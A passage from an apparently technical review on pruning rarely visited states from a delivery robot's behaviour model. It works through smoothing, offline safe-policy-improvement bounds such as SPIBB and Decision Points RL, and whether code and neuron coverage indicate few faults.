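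This rule requires the most data about dangerous situations, which may also be rare. If driving on over a wet floor can injure someone, the operator needs 299 encounters and has 4. The operator should stage more wet floors or say openly what the model assumes about them. Deleting the state would make no sense, since its threshold is high because it is dangerous.

### Five treatments of the same four encounters

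The model still needs some way to treat a state that stays below the threshold. For this comparison, the hazard is continuing to drive on a wet floor, whether or not a collision follows. The estimated hazard per run is the share of runs that met a wet floor (4/1,000) multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to continuing to drive there.

| Treatment of "wet floor" | Probability of driving on there | Hazard per run | Hazardous runs in 30,000 |
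|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the state | None (no such state) | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the raw frequencies | 0/4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive smoothing with constant 1 | 1/6 = 17% | 0.067% | 20 |
| Uniformly random choice between the two actions | 1/2 = 50% | 0.2% | 60 |
| Catch-all state counted as unsafe | Counted as 1 | 0.4% | 120 |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from convention. Three of the rows are cases of additive smoothing, which is Laplace smoothing with any constant α in place of 1. An option that occurred c times in n visits gets the estimate

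(c + α) / (n + kα),

where k is the number of options. This is a weighted average of the observed frequency c/n and the uniform value 1/k, with weights n/(n + kα) and kα/(n + kα). For the wet floor, the log counts for 4/6 and the uniform value for 2/6. Setting α to 0 gives the raw frequency, and a very large α gives the uniformly random choice. With α = 0.1 the hazard is about 0.01% per run, and with α = 10 it is about 0.17%.

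Like the smoothed transition estimates, the result depends on how many options the modeller lists. Adding three more actions, such as reversing, would lower the hazard from 0.067% to 0.044%. Splitting the state into wet tiles and wet carpet would raise it to 0.093%, because each part has fewer visits and its estimate is therefore closer to the uniform value.

Despite this arbitrariness, zeros are worth avoiding. To predict whether an agent will reach an unsafe state, a monitor multiplies probabilities along each path, so a single zero removes every path through that transition. With sparse data, the monitor would then never warn of some reachable unsafe states. Wang and colleagues smooth for this reason, as does *Measuring the Unmeasurable* in its TraceToChain procedure. Cho and colleagues score how surprising a step is by the negative logarithm of its probability, which would be infinite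 if that probability were zero.

However, Wang and colleagues do not use smoothing for driving. A simulated car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of its control cycles, and with smoothing their strongest guarantee would require an impractical number of runs. They use raw frequencies instead and accept a weaker guarantee. This brings back the assumption that a transition absent from the data has probability zero.

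The catch-all is the only treatment in the table that can't understate the robot's propensity to drive on, because the robot can't drive over wet floors more often than it meets them. The 0.4% is still an estimate, since four encounters in 1,000 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with wet floors in up to 0.9% of runs. If the operator sends all twelve rare states to the same catch-all, up to 3% of runs count as unsafe, and the operator can no longer learn much about wet floors from that figure.

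Deleting rare entries can be reasonable if a missing entry triggers an alarm. Suppose the robot had driven on in one of its four encounters with a wet floor. Cho and colleagues' method would drop that transition, because it occurred once and the state had another way out, but would keep the "wet floor" state, because it never drops states. A monitor that compares new runs with the machine would then flag the next such move as unknown. But a risk calculation using only the machine's remaining transitions would assign zero probability to driving on, even though the robot had already done it. Alarms from missing transitions are also weak evidence by themselves. In Cho and colleagues' tests, replay fitness predicted failed runs no better than chance, whereas scores based on smoothed probabilities and other details of each state did much better.

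### How pruning raises reported coverage

Pruning raises the coverage of tests the same way it raises the coverage of the log, by shrinking the denominator. If the operator's tests reach 27 of the 28 states left after pruning, the operator can report 96% state coverage. Measured against all 40 states in the log, coverage is 68%.

A stricter visit threshold makes this worse. If the operator raises it until only 20 very common states remain and the tests reach all of them, reported coverage rises to 100%. The team appears to have demanded more evidence, although the tests reach nothing new.

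A weighted fault model avoids the problem if someone defines the model before pruning, because its total includes errors that no run or test has produced. Without such a model, the operator should report both fractions and list the deleted states with their counts.

### Pruning the policy itself

So far, deleting a state has changed only a description of the robot, but if the operator prunes the robot's policy, the robot may behave differently.

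Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, tested this with trained agents in a small grid world, the CartPole pole-balancing task and several Atari games. They wanted simpler policies that follow the original policy only in important states and take a default action elsewhere, usually repeating the previous action. To find the important states, they ran the agent many times and replaced its choices with the default in randomly selected states. They gave the highest rank to states where the replacement tended to coincide with failure.

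This ranking worked well in many of the environments. In CartPole, the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original performance while keeping the original choices in 31% of states, compared with 65% for a random ranking. Ranking states by visit frequency did much worse when Pouget and colleagues measured how many steps still relied on the original policy. It seemed to work when they counted states instead, but mainly because the most visited states account for most of the steps. The pole is usually near the centre, but the policy's choice matters most in the rarer states where the pole is about to fall.

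The pruned agents also met many states that were absent from the ranking data, and there they took the default action. In the game Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were new. Even with the original choices restored in every ranked state, the agent recovered only 30% of the original performance. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90% of the original performance.

Such gaps matter partly because pruning changes where the agent goes. Pouget and colleagues found that restoring an original choice could make the agent fail by sending it down a path where other choices were still missing. Visit counts from the original policy therefore don't show which states the pruned policy will need.

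Repeating the previous action by default would be dangerous for the delivery robot, because it is driving when it reaches a wet floor. If the operator removes "wet floor" from its policy because four visits are too few, the robot would drive on every time. It never did so in 1,000 runs, but would now do so in about 0.4% of runs, while the pruned transition model would still assign the hazard a probability of zero.

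Pouget and colleagues suggest longer ranking runs, a coarser division into states, or keeping the original policy in every state that the ranking data don't contain. If the last option were applied to states below a visit threshold, it would be a fallback to the baseline policy, and the robot would keep stopping at wet floors.

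## Performance guarantees that rest on a count threshold

If a new policy copies the old one wherever data are scarce, mathematicians can prove that its average performance will be nearly as good as the old one's, or better. Several of these proofs use a visit threshold, but they don't justify a threshold of 5, because even for a world of 25 states they require hundreds of thousands to millions of visits per state–action pair. They also limit only the loss in average performance, so an operator can't use them to predict what would happen if the robot drove on over a wet floor.

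### Learning a policy from a fixed log

Suppose the operator wants a faster robot but can't let it experiment in the building. A program must compute a new policy from the 1,000 recorded runs alone, a task called batch or offline reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward at each step of a run, and the return of the run is the discounted sum of these rewards. A reward t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps after the start counts for 8% of its value. The performance of a policy is its average return over many runs.

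The obvious method, building an MDP from the counts and computing its highest-return policy, often goes wrong because it favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. If an action succeeded by luck both times the old policy took it, the learned MDP gives it a 100% success rate, and the new policy takes it at every opportunity.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes demonstrated the problem in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), using a grid of 25 cells with four directions of movement. A move succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise goes sideways or backwards, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. The old policy scored 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 random logs for each log size. The obvious method beat the old policy on average, but the policies it learned from the 1% of logs where it did worst were very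 poor. Large logs did not always help, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice.

Counts appear in the theorems because they limit this kind of error. After n visits to a state–action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is roughly proportional to 1/√n. These errors accumulate over a run, whose effective length is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. If every pair has enough visits, the learned MDP gives nearly the right return for every policy, so the best policy in the learned MDP is also close to the best in the real one.

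### Copying the old policy below the threshold

Real logs almost never contain enough visits to every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), needs only some of the pairs to be well visited. It takes the log, a threshold N∧ and the old policy's actual action probabilities, called the baseline. If a pair has fewer than N∧ visits, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-visited action with the highest estimated return. SPIBB then recalculates the returns under the new policy and reassigns the probabilities, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

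In one example, the baseline takes four actions with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and their estimated returns are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The visit counts for the first and fourth actions are below the threshold, so SPIBB leaves them at 10% and 20% and gives the remaining 70% to the third action. The fourth has the highest estimated return, but too few visits to justify taking it more often.

For wet floors, the robot's log records four instances of stopping and none of driving on. Both counts are below the threshold of 5, so the new policy would choose each action with the same probability as the old one. SPIBB therefore doesn't prohibit driving on, even though the log contains no example of it. If the old software drives on at 17% of wet floors, the new policy will too.

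Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about the case where every pair is well visited. It gives the threshold

N∧ = 8·V_max² / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ),

where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, ζ the tolerated loss, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. If every pair has at least N∧ visits, the obvious method finds a policy within ζ of the best possible one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 8.2 million visits per pair.

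With the same settings, the count threshold for the robot, with its 40 states and two actions per state, would be about 11.5 million. At four wet floors per 1,000 runs, the robot would need nearly 3 billion runs to stop on 11.5 million wet floors.

The theorem for SPIBB itself lets N∧ take any value, however few pairs reach it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance falls short of the baseline's by no more than

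(4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ)) − I,

where I is the new policy's estimated improvement in the learned MDP. The logarithm belongs under the root, as it stands in the proof and in the restatement by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. Outside the root, it would raise the required threshold about 26-fold. For the 25-state grid, and before subtracting I, a tolerated loss of 0.1 requires about 32.8 million visits. This is four times the earlier figure because of an extra factor of 2 in the proof, which Laroche and colleagues believe is unnecessary but have not been able to remove.

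The proof combines each well-visited action with any rare baseline actions that follow it into one long step, instead of estimating the effects of rare pairs one by one. Because the baseline produced the log, the log contains at least N∧ samples of where each long step leads, including whatever the rare actions did along the way. For example, if the robot often turns into the lobby and occasionally meets a wet floor there, the proof uses the average outcome of turning into the lobby. This requires the new policy to act on wet floors just as the baseline did. It also requires many trips through the lobby, since five trips could easily include no wet floor.

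Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of around 5 to 20 in their experiments. For the 25-cell grid, a threshold of 20 gives a guaranteed maximum loss of about 128, minus the estimated improvement. Returns in that grid lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem provides no protection. If the operator set N∧ to the millions that the theorem needs, every pair in the robot's log would fall below it, and SPIBB would return the old policy unchanged, which is certainly safe but no faster.

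SPIBB nevertheless worked well at these low thresholds. In the grid, its policies were at least as good as the baseline even in the worst 1% of logs, with a slight exception when both the threshold and the log were very small. On randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and a very good baseline, it was the only method tested that remained safe in the worst 1%. A simulated helicopter task used a neural network and replaced exact counts with similarity to recorded states. There, a threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average, but improving the worst 10% of runs took a threshold of at least 8.

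These results are good evidence that small thresholds can prevent large losses in similar tasks. They came from simulators in which Laroche and colleagues could measure each new policy's actual performance. An operator who chooses a threshold of 10 because it worked in a 50-state simulation is relying on the building being similar to that simulation, and the theorem gives no further support for that choice.

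### A bound for pruned policies

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which are unavailable if, say, a person drove the robot. Simão and colleagues estimate them from the log. In visited states they use the recorded frequencies N(s, a)/N(s), and in unvisited states they give every action the same probability. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using this estimate adds no more than

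(2·R_max / (1 − γ)) · √((3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

to the possible loss, where R_max is the largest reward and N the number of recorded runs.

Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, present the same expression as a bound on the performance lost by pruning a policy, and credit it to Simão and colleagues. They describe the pruned policy as one that "acts randomly under some state visitation threshold", but in their formula that threshold is zero. The pruned policy therefore acts randomly only in states with no visits and uses the recorded frequencies everywhere else, which makes it identical to Simão and colleagues' estimated baseline. The constants and the confidence level also match the original, so the credit is correct. Because the threshold is zero, the bound doesn't apply to a policy from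 which every state with fewer than 5 visits has been deleted.

The bound is loose even for a threshold of zero. With 100 state–action pairs, γ = 0.95, a largest reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, it limits the difference in return to 15.8 after 1,000 runs and 1.58 after 100,000, with 90% confidence. Returns in this setting can't exceed 20. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 250,000 runs.

The bound is so loose because its proof allows for errors in every state-action pair at once. A policy's return depends only on how often it visits each pair, so Simão and colleagues compare how often the true baseline and its copy visit each pair with how often that pair appears in the log. They prove that the frequencies in the log are close to the true baseline's long-run frequencies. They argue more informally that the copy should match the log at least as well as it would match an independent sample, because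 it was built from that log.

A simpler argument works better for a threshold of 5, provided that the operator has the old policy and keeps its choices unchanged in the 28 common states. The pruned robot then behaves like the old one until it first leaves those states. The twelve rare states occurred in at most 30 of the 1,000 runs, and by the Good–Turing estimate, about 6 more runs per 1,000 would reach new states. Only about 3.6% of runs can therefore turn out differently. If returns lie between 0 and 20, the average changes by at most about 0.72. This is an estimate, not a confidence limit, but it is less than a twentieth of 15.8.

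The same calculation shows that the average return can change very little even when behaviour in a rare situation becomes much worse. Suppose the pruned robot drives over every wet floor instead of stopping harmlessly, and each time it collides and loses 20 points. Wet floors occur in 0.4% of runs, so the average return falls by only 0.08.

### Avoiding what the data barely cover

Some methods try to find the best policy that the data support, whatever the old policy did. Traditional theorems about these methods assume concentrability, which means that how often any possible policy would visit a state–action pair, divided by how often the pair occurs in the data, never exceeds a constant C. If a pair makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps but some policy would make it 1 in 100, C must be at least 100. If the old policy never drives on over wet floors, the robot's log violates the assumption,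 because some other policy would drive on and the ratio is then infinite.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, object that the assumption has to hold even for policies nobody would want. Suppose there are two actions, a good one that appears often in the data and a bad one that almost never does. Recommending the good action should be easy, yet C has to be large enough for a policy that always takes the bad one.

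Their own method replaces this assumption with a density filter. It estimates the share of the data that each pair makes up, μ̂(s, a), and keeps the pair only if

μ̂(s, a) ≥ b.

For a log of n steps, a minimum count of n₀ corresponds to b = n₀/n. The method gives every excluded pair a return of zero, the lowest possible value in this setting, so the new policy tends to avoid actions that may lead to excluded pairs.

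Filtering on the state and action together matters because some earlier methods looked only at how often an action was chosen in its state. The robot stopped at all four wet floors, so stopping would pass such a filter with a frequency of 100%, even though the estimate of where stopping leads relies on just four visits. In small test problems, Liu and colleagues found that these methods began to fail as the dataset grew, because rare states then appeared a few times each, too few for reliable estimates. The methods recovered only once the dataset was very large.

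The density filter gives no guidance within a state whose actions are all excluded. With a minimum count of 5, stopping and driving on would both have a value of zero when the robot is on a wet floor, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. The method would steer the robot away from wet floors, but the robot can't always avoid them. The operator would still need a fallback for such states, perhaps the old policy.

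Liu and colleagues' theorem compares the new policy with any policy that leaves the covered pairs with probability at most ε_ζ. The two main terms in the possible loss are proportional to

(U/b) · V_max / ((1 − γ)³·√n) and V_max·ε_ζ / (1 − γ),

where U is an upper limit on how concentrated any policy's visits can be. The first term also contains a factor for the number of policies and value functions considered, and further terms cover errors in μ̂ and in the functions used. If the best policy stays within the data, the new one will be nearly as good given enough data. If the best policy would drive on over wet floors, the theorem makes no comparison with it.

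If the minimum count n₀ stays fixed, this theorem's guarantee does not improve as the log grows. Substituting b = n₀/n makes the first term of the bound proportional to √n/n₀. If the operator keeps n₀ at 5 while the log grows from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, that term becomes ten times larger. The bound shrinks only if n₀ grows faster than √n.

In tests on pole balancing with 10,000 recorded steps, the density filter did better than either copying the old policy or optimising without a filter. The reported results use the best of three settings of b, equivalent to 1, 10 and 50 visits. An operator usually can't compare settings this way, because that requires trying the resulting policies in the real system. Liu and colleagues suggest using the log alone to calculate how often the new policy's choices in the recorded states pass the filter, and lowering b if the share is too small.

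MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, is similarly pessimistic. It divides state–action pairs into known and unknown, and sends the simulated system to a heavily penalised final state if it tries an unknown one. R-max, an older algorithm for systems that can experiment, instead assumes that a pair leads to the highest possible reward until it has been visited a set number of times, which encourages the system to try it. The robot has a count of zero for "drive on", so MOReL would avoid that action and R-max would take it. Neither assumption comes from evidence about wet floors. Trying the action will correct R-max's assumption if it is wrong, so the algorithm is suitable only where collisions during learning are acceptable.

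### Changing only well-supported decisions

A method that requires every later state to be well visited can reject an action whose overall outcome is known quite precisely. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a start state that offers three actions. The old policy usually takes a middle road with a mediocre outcome. The other two actions each lead into a "forest" of many states, one with good outcomes and one with bad. Each forest state is rare in the data, so Liu and colleagues' method excludes even the good forest. Lowering the threshold may let in the bad one too.

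The robot could face the same situation in an open-plan office. Suppose 200 runs crossed the office, each taking a different route between the desks, and almost all arrived early. No position near a desk has many visits, but the decision to enter the office has 200 recorded outcomes.

Decision Points RL, the method of Sharma and colleagues, uses those outcomes directly by averaging the logged returns that followed each action in each state. A state is a decision point if at least one action there has N∧ or more visits and an estimated return no lower than the old policy's average from that state. The new policy chooses among such actions at decision points and follows the old policy everywhere else, so the robot would use its old software on a wet floor.

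In another example, there are ten actions. The best is hard to identify, the old policy usually takes a mediocre one, and the other eight are very bad but appear too rarely in the data for this to be clear. Conservative Q-learning, which penalises departures from the old policy, took the mediocre action under a strong penalty and risked taking the bad ones under a weak penalty. SPIBB also did not consistently find a safe policy. Decision Points RL can ignore the rare actions.

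Its guarantee has a simpler form than SPIBB's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance falls short of the old policy's by at most

(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((1/N∧) · ln(C(N∧)/δ)),

where C(N∧) is the number of pairs with at least N∧ visits. The total number of states doesn't appear. For the 25-state grid, even if all 100 pairs meet the threshold, a maximum loss of 0.1 takes about 304,000 visits per pair instead of SPIBB's 32.8 million.

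| Threshold N∧ | Maximum loss under SPIBB, before subtracting the estimated improvement | Maximum loss under Decision Points RL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 25 |
| 20 | 128 | 12 |
| 50 | 81 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 300,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Returns in the grid lie between 0 and 1, so any limit above 1 is useless. Decision Points RL reduces the required count about a hundredfold, but thresholds of 5, 20 or 50 still give no meaningful guarantee. Engelen and colleagues' pooling method raises the counts instead of lowering the threshold.

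Sharma and colleagues also applied their method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with a threshold of 50 similar situations. The resulting policy left more than 95% of decisions to the doctors. It was the only policy tested whose estimated performance exceeded the doctors', but that estimate came from the old records, not from treating patients. Because the policy defers so often, a doctor can review its few proposed changes much more easily than a whole new policy.

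Studies disagree about how much it matters if SPIBB has to estimate the old policy. Simão and colleagues found little loss of performance, whereas Sharma and colleagues found clearly worse results in the worst cases. Sharma and colleagues tested a "careless expert" in a grid of 100 cells, which acts optimally except in a few states, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues also report failures when SPIBB copies estimates from rare transitions. The robot can easily avoid the problem by keeping the old software and calling it whenever a state's count is below the threshold.

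### States that no policy reaches often

All these counts describe what the robot visited under the old policy. It met a wet floor in 0.4% of those runs, but if wet floors are mostly in the lobby, it might meet one in 10% of runs under a policy that always takes it through the lobby.

A better criterion for pruning is how often any policy could reach a state. Chen, Pacchiano and Zhang (2024), in *State-free Reinforcement Learning*, define a state as ε-reachable if some policy is expected to visit it more than ε times per run. Their algorithm starts without a list of states and learns by acting in the environment. It merges all states it hasn't yet confirmed as ε-reachable into one placeholder state for each time step. When it confirms a new state, it adds the state to its model and restarts the learning procedure.

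The loss from discarding the other states is at most on the order of ε·H·|S| per run, where H is the number of steps and |S| the number of reachable states. With ε = 0.001, 20 steps and 40 states, this comes to 0.8 out of a maximum loss of 20. The reasoning resembles the argument about the robot's 28 common states. If each of 40 states turns up in at most 0.1% of runs, at most 4% of runs can be affected. Here, however, the limit holds for every policy, including untried ones.

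An operator can't establish from a fixed log that a state is unreachable in this sense. None of the robot's 1,000 deliveries used the ramp to the loading bay, but a policy that drives straight to the ramp would reach it every time. Even for a single policy, the operator would need 2,995 runs without a visit to show with 95% confidence that the policy reaches a state in at most 0.1% of runs. The operator would need such evidence for policies designed to reach the state, which means letting the robot explore.

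An operator who is considering only a few policies can explore selectively. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that it is nearly enough to learn how one reference policy behaves and then study where the others differ from it. In their example, two policies differ only in rare states, reached with probability at most 3ε. Exploring those states directly greatly reduces the data needed, but any reliable method still needs at least about (1/ε)·ln(1/(2.4δ)) runs to learn how often each one occurs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 212 runs.

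This example also shows why pruning states by visit count is risky. The two policies differ only in the rare states, so they would look identical if a modeller deleted those states. Similarly, an operator comparing the robot's old policy with one that drives on over wet floors needs to study wet floors above all. The operator can already estimate roughly how often wet floors occur from the ordinary log, and could stage some to learn what happens when the robot drives on.

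### Average returns and untaken actions

A guarantee about average return allows a policy to make some outcomes worse if it improves others enough. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 10 points, a late one 6 and a collision −100, without discounting. In every 1,000 runs, a new policy turns 150 late deliveries into on-time ones, which gains 600 points, and turns five on-time deliveries into collisions, which loses 550. The average return rises, so the new policy counts as a safe improvement despite five more collisions.

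The operator can address this by scoring only collisions, with −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. But a tolerated loss of 0.1 then permits ten more collisions per 100 runs. Since the required count grows with 1/ζ², limiting the increase to one collision per 1,000 runs would raise the 8.2 million visits for the 25-state grid to 82 billion. The operator would also have to remove discounting or make it much weaker, because otherwise a collision late in a run would hardly affect the score. Weaker discounting raises the required count further.

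No theorem of this kind predicts what an untaken action would do. SPIBB gives the action the same probability as the old policy did, the density filter assigns it the lowest value, and Decision Points RL follows the old policy in that state. If the robot's old policy always stops on wet floors, a SPIBB policy does too, so the guarantee holds however dangerous driving on would be. If an engineer later changes the policy so that the robot drives on, the guarantee no longer applies, even where driving on is harmless.

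## Coverage of code and of neural networks as evidence of few faults

Research on real software gives only weak support for trusting a program because tests execute 96% of its statements. An operator who trusts the robot's model because tests reach 96% of its states is reasoning the same way. Coverage shows what the tests have missed, but it is a poor predictor of how many faults remain. The evidence that high coverage indicates few faults is even weaker for neural networks.

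### Statements, branches and conditions

Branch coverage requires more than executing every statement (statement coverage): every decision, such as an "if", has to come out both true and false. Consider a short program that sets the robot's speed in decimetres per second:

```
speed = 10
if floor_is_wet:    speed = speed - 6
if parcel_is_heavy: speed = speed - 5
return speed
```

One test uses a wet floor and a light parcel and gets a speed of 4. Another uses a dry floor and a heavy parcel and gets 5. Both results are correct, and each "if" condition has been both true and false, so branch coverage is 100%. But on a wet floor with a heavy parcel, the speed is −1 and the robot drives backwards.

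A single test with a wet floor and a heavy parcel executes every statement and would expose the fault, even though it covers only half of the branch outcomes. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, meaning that any tests that achieve branch coverage also achieve statement coverage. Kim and colleagues point out that theory doesn't guarantee that a subsuming criterion detects more faults, and that experiments have not settled whether it does.

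Many decisions combine several conditions. Suppose the robot should drive on if

(path clear AND floor dry) OR supervisor override.

Two tests are enough for branch coverage, for example one with a clear path and a dry floor and one with a blocked path and a wet floor, both without an override. Both would also pass if the programmer had typed OR instead of AND. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. In its basic form, it requires a pair of tests for each condition that differ only in that condition and produce different decisions. Four tests do this here:

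| Test | Path clear | Floor dry | Override | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the path, tests 1 and 3 the floor, and tests 3 and 4 the override. Test 2 also catches the mistaken OR. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

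MC/DC needs fewer tests because it leaves out some combinations of conditions, and a fault can affect only those combinations. If the programmer had written "path clear EQUALS floor dry" instead of using AND, all four tests would still pass, but the robot would drive on when the path is blocked and the floor is wet. In the speed program, each decision has only one condition, so the two tests that missed the fault also satisfy MC/DC.

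None of these criteria can reveal a check that the programmer forgot to write. If the robot should stop for a fire alarm but the code never reads the alarm, the missing check doesn't appear as an uncovered branch. Similarly, the robot's log doesn't show that the ramp to the loading bay is missing from it.

### What aviation uses coverage for

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets the coverage criterion according to how serious a failure would be. It requires statement coverage where a failure would have major effects, adds branch coverage where the effects would be hazardous, and adds MC/DC where they would be catastrophic.

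Even at the strictest level, engineers derive tests from the requirements rather than writing them just to raise the coverage percentage. They run the tests and then look for code that the tests did not exercise. A test may be missing, the code may do something no requirement mentions, or the code may serve no purpose. The engineers may also have deliberately deactivated the code in this aircraft. They have to find out which, because each case needs a different remedy.

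The operator could treat the twelve rare states in the robot's log the same way, asking for each one whether the deliveries were too uniform, whether the specification overlooked it, or whether the robot should never reach it. Deleting purposeless code from avionics software ensures that the aircraft can't execute it, but pruning "wet floor" from a model doesn't remove wet floors from the building.

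### Does higher code coverage find more faults?

To study this question on a large scale, researchers need programs with known faults. They usually create these programs, called mutants, by introducing small artificial errors, such as replacing "<" with "≤". A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the share of mutants killed is a measure of the suite's effectiveness.

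Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They measured each suite's coverage, and judged its effectiveness by the mutants it killed. The correlation between coverage and effectiveness was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but typically low to moderate when they compared only suites of the same size. Stricter coverage criteria predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage did.

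Test suite size alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose suites of 10 tests cover about 40% of a program and kill about 20% of the mutants, while suites of 100 tests cover 70% and kill 50%. In the pooled data, coverage predicts effectiveness very well, even if it predicts nothing among suites of equal size. It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that reviews software research, concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

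That conclusion depends on whether it makes sense to hold suite size fixed. Testers usually raise coverage by adding tests for code they have not yet reached, so a larger suite is part of how coverage improves. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) reject the earlier view that size is a confounding variable and argue against sorting suites into artificial size groups. They account for size without fixing it when they compare coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing.

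They also propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, which links a coverage goal to a particular fault. Suppose that 5% of wet-floor deliveries in the speed program involve a heavy parcel. A randomly chosen test that meets the goal "test a wet floor" then has a 5% chance of exposing the fault. Requiring five such tests raises this to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, so tests that meet a visit threshold of 5 will probably still miss the dangerous combination.

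*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) objects that developers usually have one test suite and want to know how good it is, rather than several to choose between. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of the share of mutants a project's suite killed, ahead of branch and path coverage. This is closer to the operator's position, since the operator has one log and no other of equal size to compare it with. But making a useful prediction this way requires data from many projects, and the operator has no collection of similar robots with known faults.

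Both 2014 studies also rely on mutants, which are faults made by changing existing code, for example by replacing one operator. Missing code, such as a forgotten check for the fire alarm, is much harder to imitate this way.

### From statements to neurons

Measuring code coverage for a neural network is almost pointless because the program executes nearly the same lines for every image. Those lines multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. What the network does depends on the weights, which are learned rather than written by hand.

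*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. In *DeepXplore*'s measurements, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. A malware detector's test set covered 100% of its neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a version of statement coverage for networks.

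Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, set the activation threshold to zero and covered every neuron in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two inputs. Further testing still found many inputs that the network handled wrongly. Both this result and the 57.7% in *DeepXplore* come from networks for the same task, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader also knows the threshold and the network's structure.

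Later criteria divide a network's behaviour more finely. DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, runs the training data through the network to find each neuron's normal range. Surprise coverage, by Kim and colleagues, measures how far a test's pattern of neuron outputs is from the patterns the training data produces.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An output above the threshold, for each neuron |
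| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of a neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below and above a neuron's training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above a neuron's training range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A place among the k highest outputs in its layer, for each neuron |
| Surprise coverage | Each interval of distance from the training data |
| State and transition coverage | Each abstract state of a recurrent network, and each move between them |

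Suppose a neuron's outputs lay between 0 and 10 during training, and four tests produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. If the training range is divided into k = 5 equal sections, the tests reach two of them, so multisection coverage for this neuron is 40%. The output of 12 satisfies strong activation coverage because it exceeds the highest output seen in training.

Surprise coverage comes closest to addressing the operator's concern about situations missing from the data, since a high distance means an input is unlike the training examples. But the percentage depends on the maximum distance the designer chooses. If tests cover every interval of width 1 up to a distance of 4, surprise coverage is 80% with a maximum of 5 and 40% with a maximum of 10. Someone also has to know the correct answer for each surprising input, or the test can't show whether the network got it right.

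DeepCruiser and DeepStellar define a recurrent network's abstract states by dividing the range of each number it carries from step to step into intervals. With two numbers and ten intervals for each, there are 100 cells, and each cell is a state. If the training data visited 40 cells and the tests reach 30 of those, state coverage is 75%. Transition coverage counts the moves between cells in the same way. DeepStellar's boundary criterion also counts cells that training never visited, but only those close to visited ones.

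### Why a neuron threshold is not a branch

A statement that no test executes has no influence on the test results, but a neuron that stays below its threshold usually still influences them. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, make this difference one of their main objections to comparing neurons with statements.

Suppose the robot's network has two neurons with outputs h₁ and h₂, and the robot drives on if h₁ − 2h₂ is positive and stops otherwise. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds 0.5. One image gives h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.4, for a score of 0.1, so the robot drives on. Another gives h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.48, for a score of −0.06, so the robot stops. Both images cover only the first neuron, but the decisions differ because the second neuron's output changed.

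The comparison is better when the threshold is zero and the network uses ReLU neurons, which output zero, and so are "off", whenever their input sum is negative. But two well-chosen inputs can switch each of 100 neurons on at least once while testing only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The speed program failed because of one untested combination of just two branches.

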